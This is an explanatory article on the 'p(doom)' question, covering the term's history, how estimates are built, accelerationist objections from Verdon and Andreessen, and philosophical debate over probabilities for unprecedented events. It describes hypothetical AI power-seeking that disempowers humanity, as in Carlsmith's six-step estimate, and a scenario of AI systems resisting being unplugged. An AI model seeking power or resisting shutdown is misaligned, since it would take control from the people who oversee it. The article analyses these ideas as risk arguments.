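# "What is your p(doom)?": the demand for a number in debates between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

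## What does "what is your p(doom)?" ask, and how did it become a standard question?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who ask "what is your p(doom)?" want a single number, usually a percentage. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, describes a scale from 0 (no risk) to 100 (certain ruin). Others use a fraction of one, so a p(doom) of 0.1, the example in The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, means 10 per cent. People agree less about what counts as doom. Most mean extinction or an AI takeover, but the campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, also includes mass death from an AI-designed biological weapon or social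 collapse after a cyberattack. It also notes that many people never specify a time span.

Public arguments about how fast to build AI now often begin with this question. People who fear a catastrophe usually answer with a number, while those who want faster development often decline because they consider the number unscientific, and are then pressed for one anyway.

### A number for a belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number that states how strongly somebody believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 1 in 300 by counting past fires. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count, so every p(doom) reports a degree of confidence, as when a friend says there is a 70 per cent chance that you will both miss the train.

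Many of the figures are also conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one event if another happens. For example, the chance that you get wet if it rains is higher than the chance that you get wet overall. The philosopher Toby Ord gave both a conditional and an unconditional estimate in 2020, according to *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table that the forecasting research project AI Impacts compiled in 2023. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future) from badly aligned AI by 2120 at one in ten. He put the chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its own future at one in five if something more intelligent than humans arrives this century. The two estimates are consistent if the chance of that arrival is roughly one in two, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

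Some people build the whole estimate out of such steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk by 2070 into six, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. Strong incentives exist to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes prove much harder to build than systems that would, and that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
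4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. A year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The forecaster Peter Wildeford instead listed thirteen ways the century might go and added up the probabilities of those in which AI causes the disaster, for a total of about 25 per cent. AI Impacts also notes that some people give a figure without describing a method, and that several of those who do describe one warn that their number changes from day to day.

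### The two camps

AI safety advocates argue in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that companies or governments should therefore slow it, control it or stop it. Their roots lie in the rationalist community, an internet movement that tries to reason clearly and correct for cognitive bias, and in effective altruism, whose members look for ways to do the most good. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, traces the camp to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that turned to AI risk in 2005, and to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of a blog by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. For years this was a small research field that the technology industry supported as a form of patronage. That changed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to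 pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, reprinted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, that asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed this statement, which did not commit them to a pause, and their companies continued to develop AI.

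Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. The best-known group among them, effective accelerationism or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), dates from May 2022, when the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced it in a post that he later conceded was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and that life and intelligence are such arrangements. It adds that markets find new uses for energy better than any central planner can, and that heavy regulation suppresses the variety on which progress depends. It also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", a position that many safety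 advocates find alarming. The New Atlantis names the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, among the movement's sympathisers. Many sympathisers care little for the physics, and much of the appeal seems to lie in a complaint that the technology industry has grown timid. Jezos and a second founder, Bayeslord, have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to being guided by fear.

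### From a forum comment to the Senate

Rationalists were used to attaching probabilities to their beliefs long before anyone asked a chief executive for a p(doom), and the earliest known use of the term comes from their forum, LessWrong. On 25 May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler commented under a post in which Yudkowsky had wondered whether ours is one of the "failing" Earths among many possible ones. Tyler thought humanity's position looked pretty sweet, called the end of the world probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time, and wondered "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". Tyler suggested attention-seeking as one explanation and gave the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in a book and got people's attention. Tyler used "doom" to mean any end of the world, not just one caused by AI.

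Some of today's suspicion of p(doom) figures is about as old as the term. In another LessWrong exchange, from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, a commenter used "p(DOOM)" to argue that organisations warning of catastrophe are poor sources for its true probability. The commenter reasoned that these organisations form among the people with the highest estimates and that donors fund them in proportion to the danger the donors perceive, so the organisations will promote a large number.

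For more than a decade, rationalists and AI researchers used the expression among themselves, as shorthand and as a dark joke. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google and began to warn about the dangers of AI. Bengio soon began warning about them too. Journalists who covered the warnings started using the term. By July, Fast Company was explaining how readers could calculate their own p(doom), and ABC News in Australia said the "dark in-joke" might be one of the most important questions facing humanity.

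By late 2023 the question had become an icebreaker. In "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", published in The New York Times on 6 December 2023, Kevin Roose reported that strangers at technology events had asked for his p(doom). Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), published a day later, explained that the score runs to 100 and that a high one, such as 80, makes a person an AI "doomer". It gave its writer's own figure as "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on that scale but one in twenty if read as a probability between 0 and 1. Peter Hinssen, who speaks and writes about technology for business audiences, was asked the question at a conference and compared it to asking about somebody's health or children. The answers he heard there ranged from a few per cent to well over 50.

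On the day Roose's article appeared, the question also reached the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was hosting the eighth of nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from outside experts. The guests came from both sides of the argument. Bengio and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended, as did Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, according to the guest list that the Office of Senator Schumer published with its *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said the subject was long-term risk and "preventing doomsday scenarios", and hoped for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms".

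The prepared text does not contain the question, but people in the room told Axios that Schumer began by asking every participant for a p(doom), according to *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One of them, speaking anonymously, called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up, but he would not give a figure either. The claim that he opened the session with the question rests on unnamed sources.

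In 2024, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard started a label called p(doom) Records, but the term remained mostly confined to people who followed AI until September 2026. That month, a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, introduced millions of people to what Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), called the field's "probabilistic dialect". By October, the term was "suddenly mainstream", according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

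### How the exchange runs

Podcast hosts routinely ask guests for their p(doom). Lex Fridman's June 2025 interview with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has a chapter on the question, in which Fridman offered his own estimate of about 10 per cent. Such segments are common enough that one enthusiast, who built a search tool for 392 episodes of AI-related podcasts, used "p(doom)" to demonstrate it.

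The guest then gives a number, gives a range, or refuses, and listeners use the reply to decide which side of the debate the guest is on. Business Insider wrote in 2023 that a high figure means you think AI is developing "too fast and recklessly". Listeners can disagree about which side a moderate figure indicates.

Public tables keep a lasting record of where people stand. The most careful is the one at AI Impacts, which draws on an earlier database by the researcher Michael Aird. It gives the year of each estimate, what the person was estimating, and whether a newer estimate exists, and its compilers ask readers to treat the numbers as snapshots of someone's thinking. PauseAI's table, which appears above an invitation to join its campaign, ranks people from the highest estimate to the lowest and includes familiar dangers for comparison. Yudkowsky is above ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette,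 which would kill about 84 per cent of players with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is just above a single pull, at about 17 per cent. A year of weekly BASE jumping is further down, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is at the bottom.

Such lists get copied. Sean Thomas printed one in The Spectator in March 2024 and called most of its numbers "deeply scary". Some of its descriptions of people match PauseAI's word for word, so the two lists very probably share an origin. A Simon Fraser University page, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, sorts people by whether they believe outside controls on AI can work, and flags those who build or fund AI systems. Wikipedia's table is probably the one most readers see first. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) recounts going to that page after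 reading about Hubinger's post and finding Amodei's entry of 10 to 25 per cent.

Guests who refuse to give a number typically dismiss it as invented or, in The Spectator's phrase, "pseudo-scientific". The safety advocate usually replies that anyone who wants to speed up AI development must already think the danger is small, and asks how small. Liron Shapira's interview show Doom Debates specialises in pressing guests for an answer, and their figures often appear in the episode titles.

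## Why do accelerationists refuse to give a number?

Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc, explained his refusal in December 2023 on episode 407 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Fridman had posted a poll about p(doom) the day before, and the answers had split between people who thought doom very likely and people who thought it very unlikely. When Fridman asked for the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans, Verdon said he was "not a fan of that calculation". He spent about three minutes explaining why, mostly with ideas from physics, in which he trained, and concluded that he had no p(doom).

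### Verdon's answer, step by step

Verdon begins by complaining that people "just throw numbers out there". He says that to calculate the probability properly, you would model the world as a Markov process and then compute a "stochastic path integral" over all possible futures.

A Markov process, or Markov chain, is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. A toy example is a world that can be calm, in crisis or doomed. Each decade, a calm world has a 10 per cent chance of falling into crisis. A world in crisis has a 20 per cent chance of doom and otherwise becomes calm again. Doom is permanent. If the world starts out calm, its chance of doom within two decades is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Within three decades, the crisis that leads to doom can come in the first or second decade, so the chance is 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.038, or 3.8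 per cent.

A path integral, a term from quantum mechanics, is a sum of this kind over every route a system could take. In the stochastic version, each route is weighted by its probability. The real world has vastly more routes than the toy one. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion states, and ten steps among those states allow roughly 10<sup>90</sup> histories. Verdon argues that nobody who offers a p(doom) has calculated anything like this sum.

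That is true, but the harder problem is that nobody knows the real equivalents of the toy world's 10 and 20 per cent, and a bigger computer would not supply them. The number of futures is a smaller obstacle because a computer can simulate a random sample of them. If the true chance of doom were 10 per cent, 10,000 simulated histories would usually give an answer within 0.6 of a percentage point, however many histories were possible.

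People also sample futures by imagining them, and Verdon thinks they do it badly. He argues that evolution favoured ancestors who dwelt on frightening outcomes, and that people "of higher neuroticism" picture futures in which everything goes wrong and then treat those as a fair sample. He calls this a failure to normalise, meaning that they never divide by the whole space of possibilities. If you picture ten futures and eight are terrible, the 80 per cent may only describe your imagination. The worry is reasonable, but Verdon doesn't measure the bias, and it could also run the other way. Earlier in the interview he says he set out to build a movement of "viral optimism", because he thinks expecting a good future makes one more likely. Members of such a movement may well picture too many pleasant futures.

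The next reason is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast. An initial error of size δ grows to about δe<sup>λt</sup> after time t, where λ is the exponent. If the error doubles every year, it is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. Even a perfect model of society would therefore eventually fail to predict events, because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Verdon compares this to Google's "quantum supremacy" experiment, which tested a quantum computer against ordinary ones. He was in the room for the simulations, and says that the biggest supercomputer in the world could not estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes.

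Chaos prevents some forecasts but not others. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July in three years' time, but they can say how often it rains there in July. A p(doom) is closer to the second kind of forecast, although it lacks the weather records (whether an event without any record can have a probability is a separate dispute). The Google comparison is also odd support for having no number, because quantum theory gives every outcome of that experiment a definite probability, though it is hard to compute. Chaos doesn't support optimism either, since anyone who cannot see far enough ahead to predict doom cannot rule it out.

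Finally, Verdon argues that people who could forecast this well would be very rich from trading stocks. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims precision, but a person can hold a rough estimate without claiming to beat the market. Traders make money by knowing something about prices that other traders have missed. Because a bet on extinction could never pay out, someone who puts its probability at 10 per cent this century has no obvious trade to make.

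### The forecasts he does make

Verdon calls for humility about the future but also makes predictions about it. He says "the only prior we have is the laws of physics" (a prior is what you believe before you look at the evidence). He takes those laws to imply that systems that grow and replicate are more likely to exist in the future, and concludes that people should accelerate. Earlier in the interview he goes further and says the future will be "better and grander statistically".

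Fridman doubted that an equation could capture human civilisation. Verdon replied that his claim was only statistical and that "we're not on stiff rails". Physicists can work out the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, so perhaps someone could likewise foresee growth without foreseeing particular events. But safety advocates can use the same defence, because they too predict a broad outcome and not the events that lead to it.

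Growth also doesn't settle whether humans will survive to benefit from it. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection favours AIs over humans, which could lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that people keep running only the AIs that are useful to them, and that this shapes AI much as people once turned wolves into dogs. It was "not clear" to him that pure AI would win out over humans working with AI, and he called a future in which humans augment themselves with AI the "most likely" one. These are judgements about probability, though he gave no figures.

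The clearest case comes right after Verdon's refusal. Fridman suggested that people could still estimate p(doom) in a philosophical sense, by looking at history and human nature. Verdon replied that one of the biggest existential risks was that a few companies, together with government, would end up controlling AI. He said history gave him a "data-driven prior" for this, and he thought it much more likely than anything based on "Sci-Fi based priors" such as the Terminator films. He did not use the word extinction, but the sci-fi scenarios he had in mind were plainly about killer machines.

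You cannot call one outcome much more likely than another without a rough idea of how likely both are. The comparison also limits the probability of the less likely outcome. If "much more likely" means at least five times as likely, the chance of a machine takeover cannot be above 20 per cent, even if concentrated control is certain. If concentrated control has a 30 per cent chance, a takeover has at most a 6 per cent chance. The concentrated control that Verdon worries about may also count as doom, since a permanent AI-backed tyranny would end most people's ability to shape the future.

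### A demand for every step

Verdon, in turn, asks "AI doomers" to trace a path through the Markov chain to doom and give "a good probability for each transition". He says that very often at least one step is unphysical or highly unlikely.

Later in the interview, Verdon says he doubts that an AI that reaches human level would suddenly work out how to manipulate matter at the nanoscale and assemble nanobots, as he says many of his opponents expect. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he says it is much harder than they think. He argues that the AI would need many samples, either from nature or from accurate, resource-intensive simulations, and that learning about the world requires a minimum amount of computation and energy. He also doubts that AI progress will suddenly take off, and expects "one big exponential" instead.

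This is more useful than his refusal, because people can argue about particular steps, such as how many experiments an AI would need or whether it could do serious harm without nanobots. Some safety advocates had already met his demand when he made it. Carlsmith did so in 2021 with a six-step estimate, and none of the steps mentions nanotechnology.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to produce low numbers, however. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each multiply to about 11 per cent, and twenty to about 1 per cent. Splitting the same story into more steps can therefore make it look less likely, unless the probability of each step is raised to match. A chain also covers only one route to doom. Verdon's own path integral would add up every route, so an impossible step would rule out only the routes that depend on it. Peter Wildeford's sum over several different disasters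 is closer to what Verdon says a real calculation requires.

Verdon is also asking for the kind of number he has just said nobody can estimate. He could reply that he is only holding his opponents to their own standard, since anyone who claims to know the overall probability should be able to show how they calculated it. But he also calls a step highly unlikely, which is itself an estimate of its probability.

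### Andreessen's charge that nothing could prove it wrong

The investor Marc Andreessen had already attacked the idea behind the number on different grounds. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). He then appeared on episode 386 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose notes link to the essay.

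In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because it treats AI as a living thing. He argues that evolution made animals fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Since AI is not alive, he says, it has no goals and does not want to kill anyone.

He also calls it "non-scientific" to argue that governments should take precautions because he cannot rule out a catastrophe. He asks people who make this argument what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. He says he gets little in reply beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!"

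A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong, a test of science usually associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. "AI will kill everyone one day" fails the test because it has no deadline, so another year of survival never contradicts it. A p(doom) of 10 per cent is no easier to refute, since it is compatible with both doom and survival. Andreessen's reported p(doom) of zero commits him to the optimists' claim that "AI will never kill everyone". That claim has a similar problem, because only everyone's death could refute it, and no one would be alive to observe that.

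People can test some of the beliefs behind either claim. If AI systems have no goals of their own, as Andreessen says, they should not resist being switched off or pursue ends that nobody gave them, and researchers can look for both. Andreessen's question about a danger zone is the most practical of the three, and later that year Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others partly answered it in a paper that Fridman read from in the Verdon interview. They proposed requiring companies to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models. Regulators would then need to agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but not on a p(doom). Verdon thought that independent auditors would appear without such a rule, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable.

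Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives. He borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" profited from the ban. In his version, the Baptists believe that AI could end the world, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out new competitors. He then offers three explanations for the Baptists' alarm: some of those who build AI exaggerate its dangers to claim importance, some safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and the whole movement has become an apocalyptic cult. The LessWrong commenter who distrusted p(DOOM) figures from organisations that live on donations made a milder version of the second point.

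An incentive is a good reason to check someone's reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning is wrong. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives is not enough. The objection about incentives also applies to him. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Verdon runs Extropic, a company that develops AI hardware. The critic Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, agrees with its conclusion because he does not think AI could plausibly kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen resorts to name-calling and never seriously addresses the question.

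Accelerationists often make the objections about bias, unpredictability, unfalsifiability and motive together, but only unpredictability and unfalsifiability count against every p(doom), including a low one. If fear inflates people's estimates, the remedy is a lower estimate. The complaint about motives gives listeners a reason to discount particular speakers, but it does not apply to a person with nothing to gain. The objections about bias and unpredictability also conflict. If the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate, nobody can know that the current estimates are too high, so Verdon weakens one of these arguments when he makes the other.

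### Jokes about doom and safety

Accelerationists often respond to p(doom) with jokes. "It's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog", Verdon told Fridman when explaining why, and he said humour had helped the movement grow quickly in its early days. He added that social media rewards polarisation and is a poor place for thoughtful discussion.

Some of the jokes are about the idea that software could want anything. In his essay of 6 June 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". But the takeover scenarios behind many p(doom) figures require only that a machine pursue a goal, which it can do without being alive. Chess programs, for example, find ways to win that their programmers did not foresee.

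Verdon's parody in the December 2023 interview addresses the number more directly. He imagined officials chasing ever more decimal places of "P safety". Once people are 99.9999 per cent safe, he said, "Maybe you want another nine", which would require full access and full surveillance. Each extra nine cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten but never to zero, so officials could keep demanding more control. The parody works well against anyone who insists on no risk at all, but it is weaker against safety advocates who say what level of risk they would accept, because that level gives officials a point at which to stop.

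A third joke reduces the neuroticism argument of 2023 to an insult aimed at people who worry about AI. In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* and asked what he says to a partygoer who fears that AI will kill everyone. "I ask them if they have an anxiety disorder", Verdon replied, before adding "No, no."

### Has Verdon changed his mind?

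Hsu and Verdon recorded the interview at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley that is popular with forecasters. Hsu did not ask Verdon for a p(doom), and Verdon did not give one. Nothing in the Manifold transcript suggests that Verdon has changed his mind about the number, but he now leads with a different argument.

Verdon argues that thinking about doom makes it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a belief that helps to make itself true. He had used the idea with Fridman, though not in his answer about p(doom). His example in 2026 is research on dangerous viruses, where people who worry about a terrible outcome explore how it might happen and then something leaks from a laboratory. If he is right, people have a reason not to spread high estimates, even accurate ones. But he also says that doom becomes a "much lower likelihood" if people stop thinking about it, which assumes that doom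 has a likelihood that can change.

He still makes confident forecasts about concentrated power. He says he can "pretty much guarantee" that self-interested people will take over control of AI if governments or companies over-centralise it, a level of certainty that few safety advocates have about extinction.

Verdon describes one possible path to disaster. He says that today's AI systems have little or no interest in keeping themselves running. If that changes, and some humans want to unplug the machines and bomb their data centres, he thinks the result could be a war between humans and machines. He blames that war on the people who feared it, and he does not give a probability for any of the steps.

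When he says "my views have evolved", he is talking about government. He used to want pure decentralisation, but now thinks some balance with central control is important. He would accept some regulation of AI in principle, but thinks having none is best for now.

Verdon also told the interviewers that he had designed Beff Jezos as a character. He said social media pushes opinion towards two extremes, so he took the position opposite to the prevailing one, even if his own opinions lay in between. His public refusals are therefore a poor guide to how likely he privately thinks a catastrophe is.

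## Can an event that has never happened have a meaningful probability?

Verdon said that nobody could calculate a p(doom), and Andreessen called the fear behind it "non-scientific". Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a more careful case against the number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, but argue that nobody has justified any particular figure for existential risk from AI, so governments should not act on one.

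They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory both trust, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these works for human extinction from AI.

### No cases to count and no theory to calculate from

Statisticians call the group of past cases behind an estimate its reference class. For a car insurer, that might be the drivers in your city. Using a different group might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that if Greece had left the euro in 2015, its exit would have been the first by any country, but also another case of a failed negotiation or of a state quitting an international agreement. Each description suggests a different starting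 estimate.

People have estimated the risk from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or to lose control of it.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AI extinction is a serious possibility, but he agrees that past cases do not settle its probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed humanity, and about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced an older one. The mathematician Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from a short record adds one to the number of times something happened, then divides by the number of chances it had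 plus two. This gives about 1 per cent (1/102) for the inventions and about 93 per cent (13/14) for the species. Alexander's history of species is loose, since fossils rarely show why a species died out, but anyone who prefers the lower estimate still has to explain why AI is more like an invention than a new species.

Even if your number is only a personal belief, you still have to decide what kind of event the belief is about, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. There are too few to show a trend, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, and they involve today's AI, while the worry is about the AI of a few decades from now.

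A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that even if this assumption were right, it could not be used to estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

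They are right that no p(doom) comes from a count of similar cases or from a tested theory, so each one rests on the forecaster's judgement.

### Can anyone forecast what people will discover?

Some critics think judgement is useless here too, because the future depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani argued this against Liron Shapira in *Is P(doom) meaningful*, an episode of Doom Debates from shortly before the 2024 US election. Chugg and Masrani host the podcast Increments and trained in statistics and machine learning. They take their view of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch.

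In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani had earlier set out Popper's 1957 argument that nobody can predict the course of history. The argument is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth scientifically, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. Deutsch similarly distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He argues more broadly against putting probabilities on beliefs about the future in The Jolly Swagman Podcast's *Against Bayesianism*.

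The argument applies to AI. Whether a catastrophe happens will depend on how people learn to build more powerful systems and whether they learn to control them, and nobody knows either today.

But you can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. Nobody knows which new medicines will be on sale in 2040, yet roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and companies plan on that basis. Popper's argument is therefore weaker than it looks. Drug companies can estimate this rate because they have a long record of trials to count, and the real difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise, is that an event that has never happened has no such record.

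Popper also allowed for predictions of what will happen under certain conditions. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pressed this point against Masrani, asking why people who study AI can't make forecasts for 2100 if climate scientists can. Masrani replied that climate science relies on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while forecasts about AI rely on trends, which do not continue indefinitely. A child who grows a foot in each of the first two years, for example, will not keep growing at that rate.

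That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but the climate in 2100 also depends on future inventions, because they will affect how much carbon people emit. Climate scientists therefore give separate results for several levels of emissions. A forecaster can likewise give the chance of catastrophe assuming companies build superintelligence by a particular method. Popper's argument permits conditional forecasts like this, though nobody yet understands AI as well as physicists understand greenhouse gases.

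Popper's argument, like Verdon's appeal to chaos, does not support optimism. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that "all the possibilities are distant", and that we should go ahead. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He compares the situation to a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Even if killing everyone were only one item on a list of a hundred things the aliens might want, the danger would not necessarily be 1 per cent, because the hundred possibilities may not be equally likely.

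Alexander adds that someone with no information should say 50 per cent. This has the same flaw as the list of a hundred. You get a half if you divide the future into doom and no doom, but a third for each outcome if you divide it into extinction, permanent tyranny and a good outcome. Nobody is that ignorant about AI, though, and he is right that anyone who thinks the danger is small must have some reason other than uncertainty.

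Masrani told Shapira "I'm an optimist about the future" and said he did not think humanity would collapse. He put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. These statements are forecasts too, so Popper's argument counts against them as much as against a p(doom) of 50 per cent.

### What a number for a one-off event means

Masrani would not say whether the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years was more than one in a million. "Numbers are meaningless", he said. Chugg said that any figure he gave would change wildly from day to day and that he would not defend it or bet on it.

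As a Bayesian, Shapira treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), he had already dismissed the Narayanan and Kapoor essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian basics. He and his guests disagreed less than it first seemed. Masrani was happy to say how strongly he believed something, even on a five-point or ten-point scale, as doctors do, but he objected to calling the result a probability because people then compare it with figures of a different kind. His example was Toby Ord, who lists a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI beside much smaller chances for volcanoes and asteroids, which scientists can estimate from physical records.

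Alexander defends giving percentages for events that have never happened in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Everyone accepts that an engineer may call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", he argues, but that could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 25 per cent chance, and a space agency would plan differently for each. A percentage says the same thing more clearly. He also thinks a percentage need not show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50 per cent for a fair coin, and also for a coin you suspect is biased if you don't know which way.

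This is true of the first toss, but not of later ones. After ten heads in a row, you should still give heads 50 per cent if you know the coin is fair, but about 92 per cent, by the same rule of Laplace's, if you began with no idea of its bias. Anyone who wants to act on a p(doom) therefore needs to know how easily new evidence would change it, which the percentage alone does not show. Alexander replies that you can ask the person who gave it.

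He also challenges critics to explain what successful forecasters are doing. Samotsvety, a forecasting team, might give a 17 per cent chance that a president will be impeached. That event is also a one-off, yet things the team calls 17 per cent likely happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an oil trader who used its figures would do better than one who guessed. If someone insists that such a number is not really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in the same way.

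In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a recorded reply to Alexander's essay, Chugg and Masrani stress that they are not defending frequentism, the view that probabilities are only long-run frequencies. The Cosmos Institute essay answers the "shmrobability" joke more directly. It argues that people should stop multiplying the number by billions of lives to set budgets if it is a rough guide to someone's feelings, and that it should meet the standards for a serious policy input if it is used as one. Alexander's example also depends on a long list of forecasts that came true or didn't, and no such list exists for extinction.

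Another defence of personal probabilities starts from betting. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Britain and Bruno de Finetti in Italy argued that you can measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. If you would pay up to £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 30 per cent. They also showed that people whose numbers break the rules of probability can accept bets that, taken together, are certain to lose money. If you give rain 60 per cent and no rain 60 per cent, you would pay £60 for a ticket on each, £120 in all, and collect £100 whatever the weather. Pruss's *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* discusses a version about accuracy instead of money. Under suitable rules for scoring forecasts, for any inconsistent set of numbers there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens.

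The betting argument applies to events that have never happened, so it answers the claim that such probabilities are meaningless. But it only requires people to be consistent. You can give doom 95 per cent and survival 5 per cent, or the reverse, and no bookmaker can exploit you. You don't need a single number either. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if doom happens, and you would buy it for no more than £2 and sell it for no less than £20. A bookmaker still can't exploit you, so "somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent" is also a consistent answer.

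In the debate, Shapira offered his guests $1,000 to their $10 on either candidate in the coming election. Chugg said he would take the bet, but agreed that he would stop accepting if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. The point where he would stop gives a number for the candidate's chance of winning. Chugg still thought this was a different kind of number from one a statistician calculates from data, but he later called betting the biggest challenge to his side.

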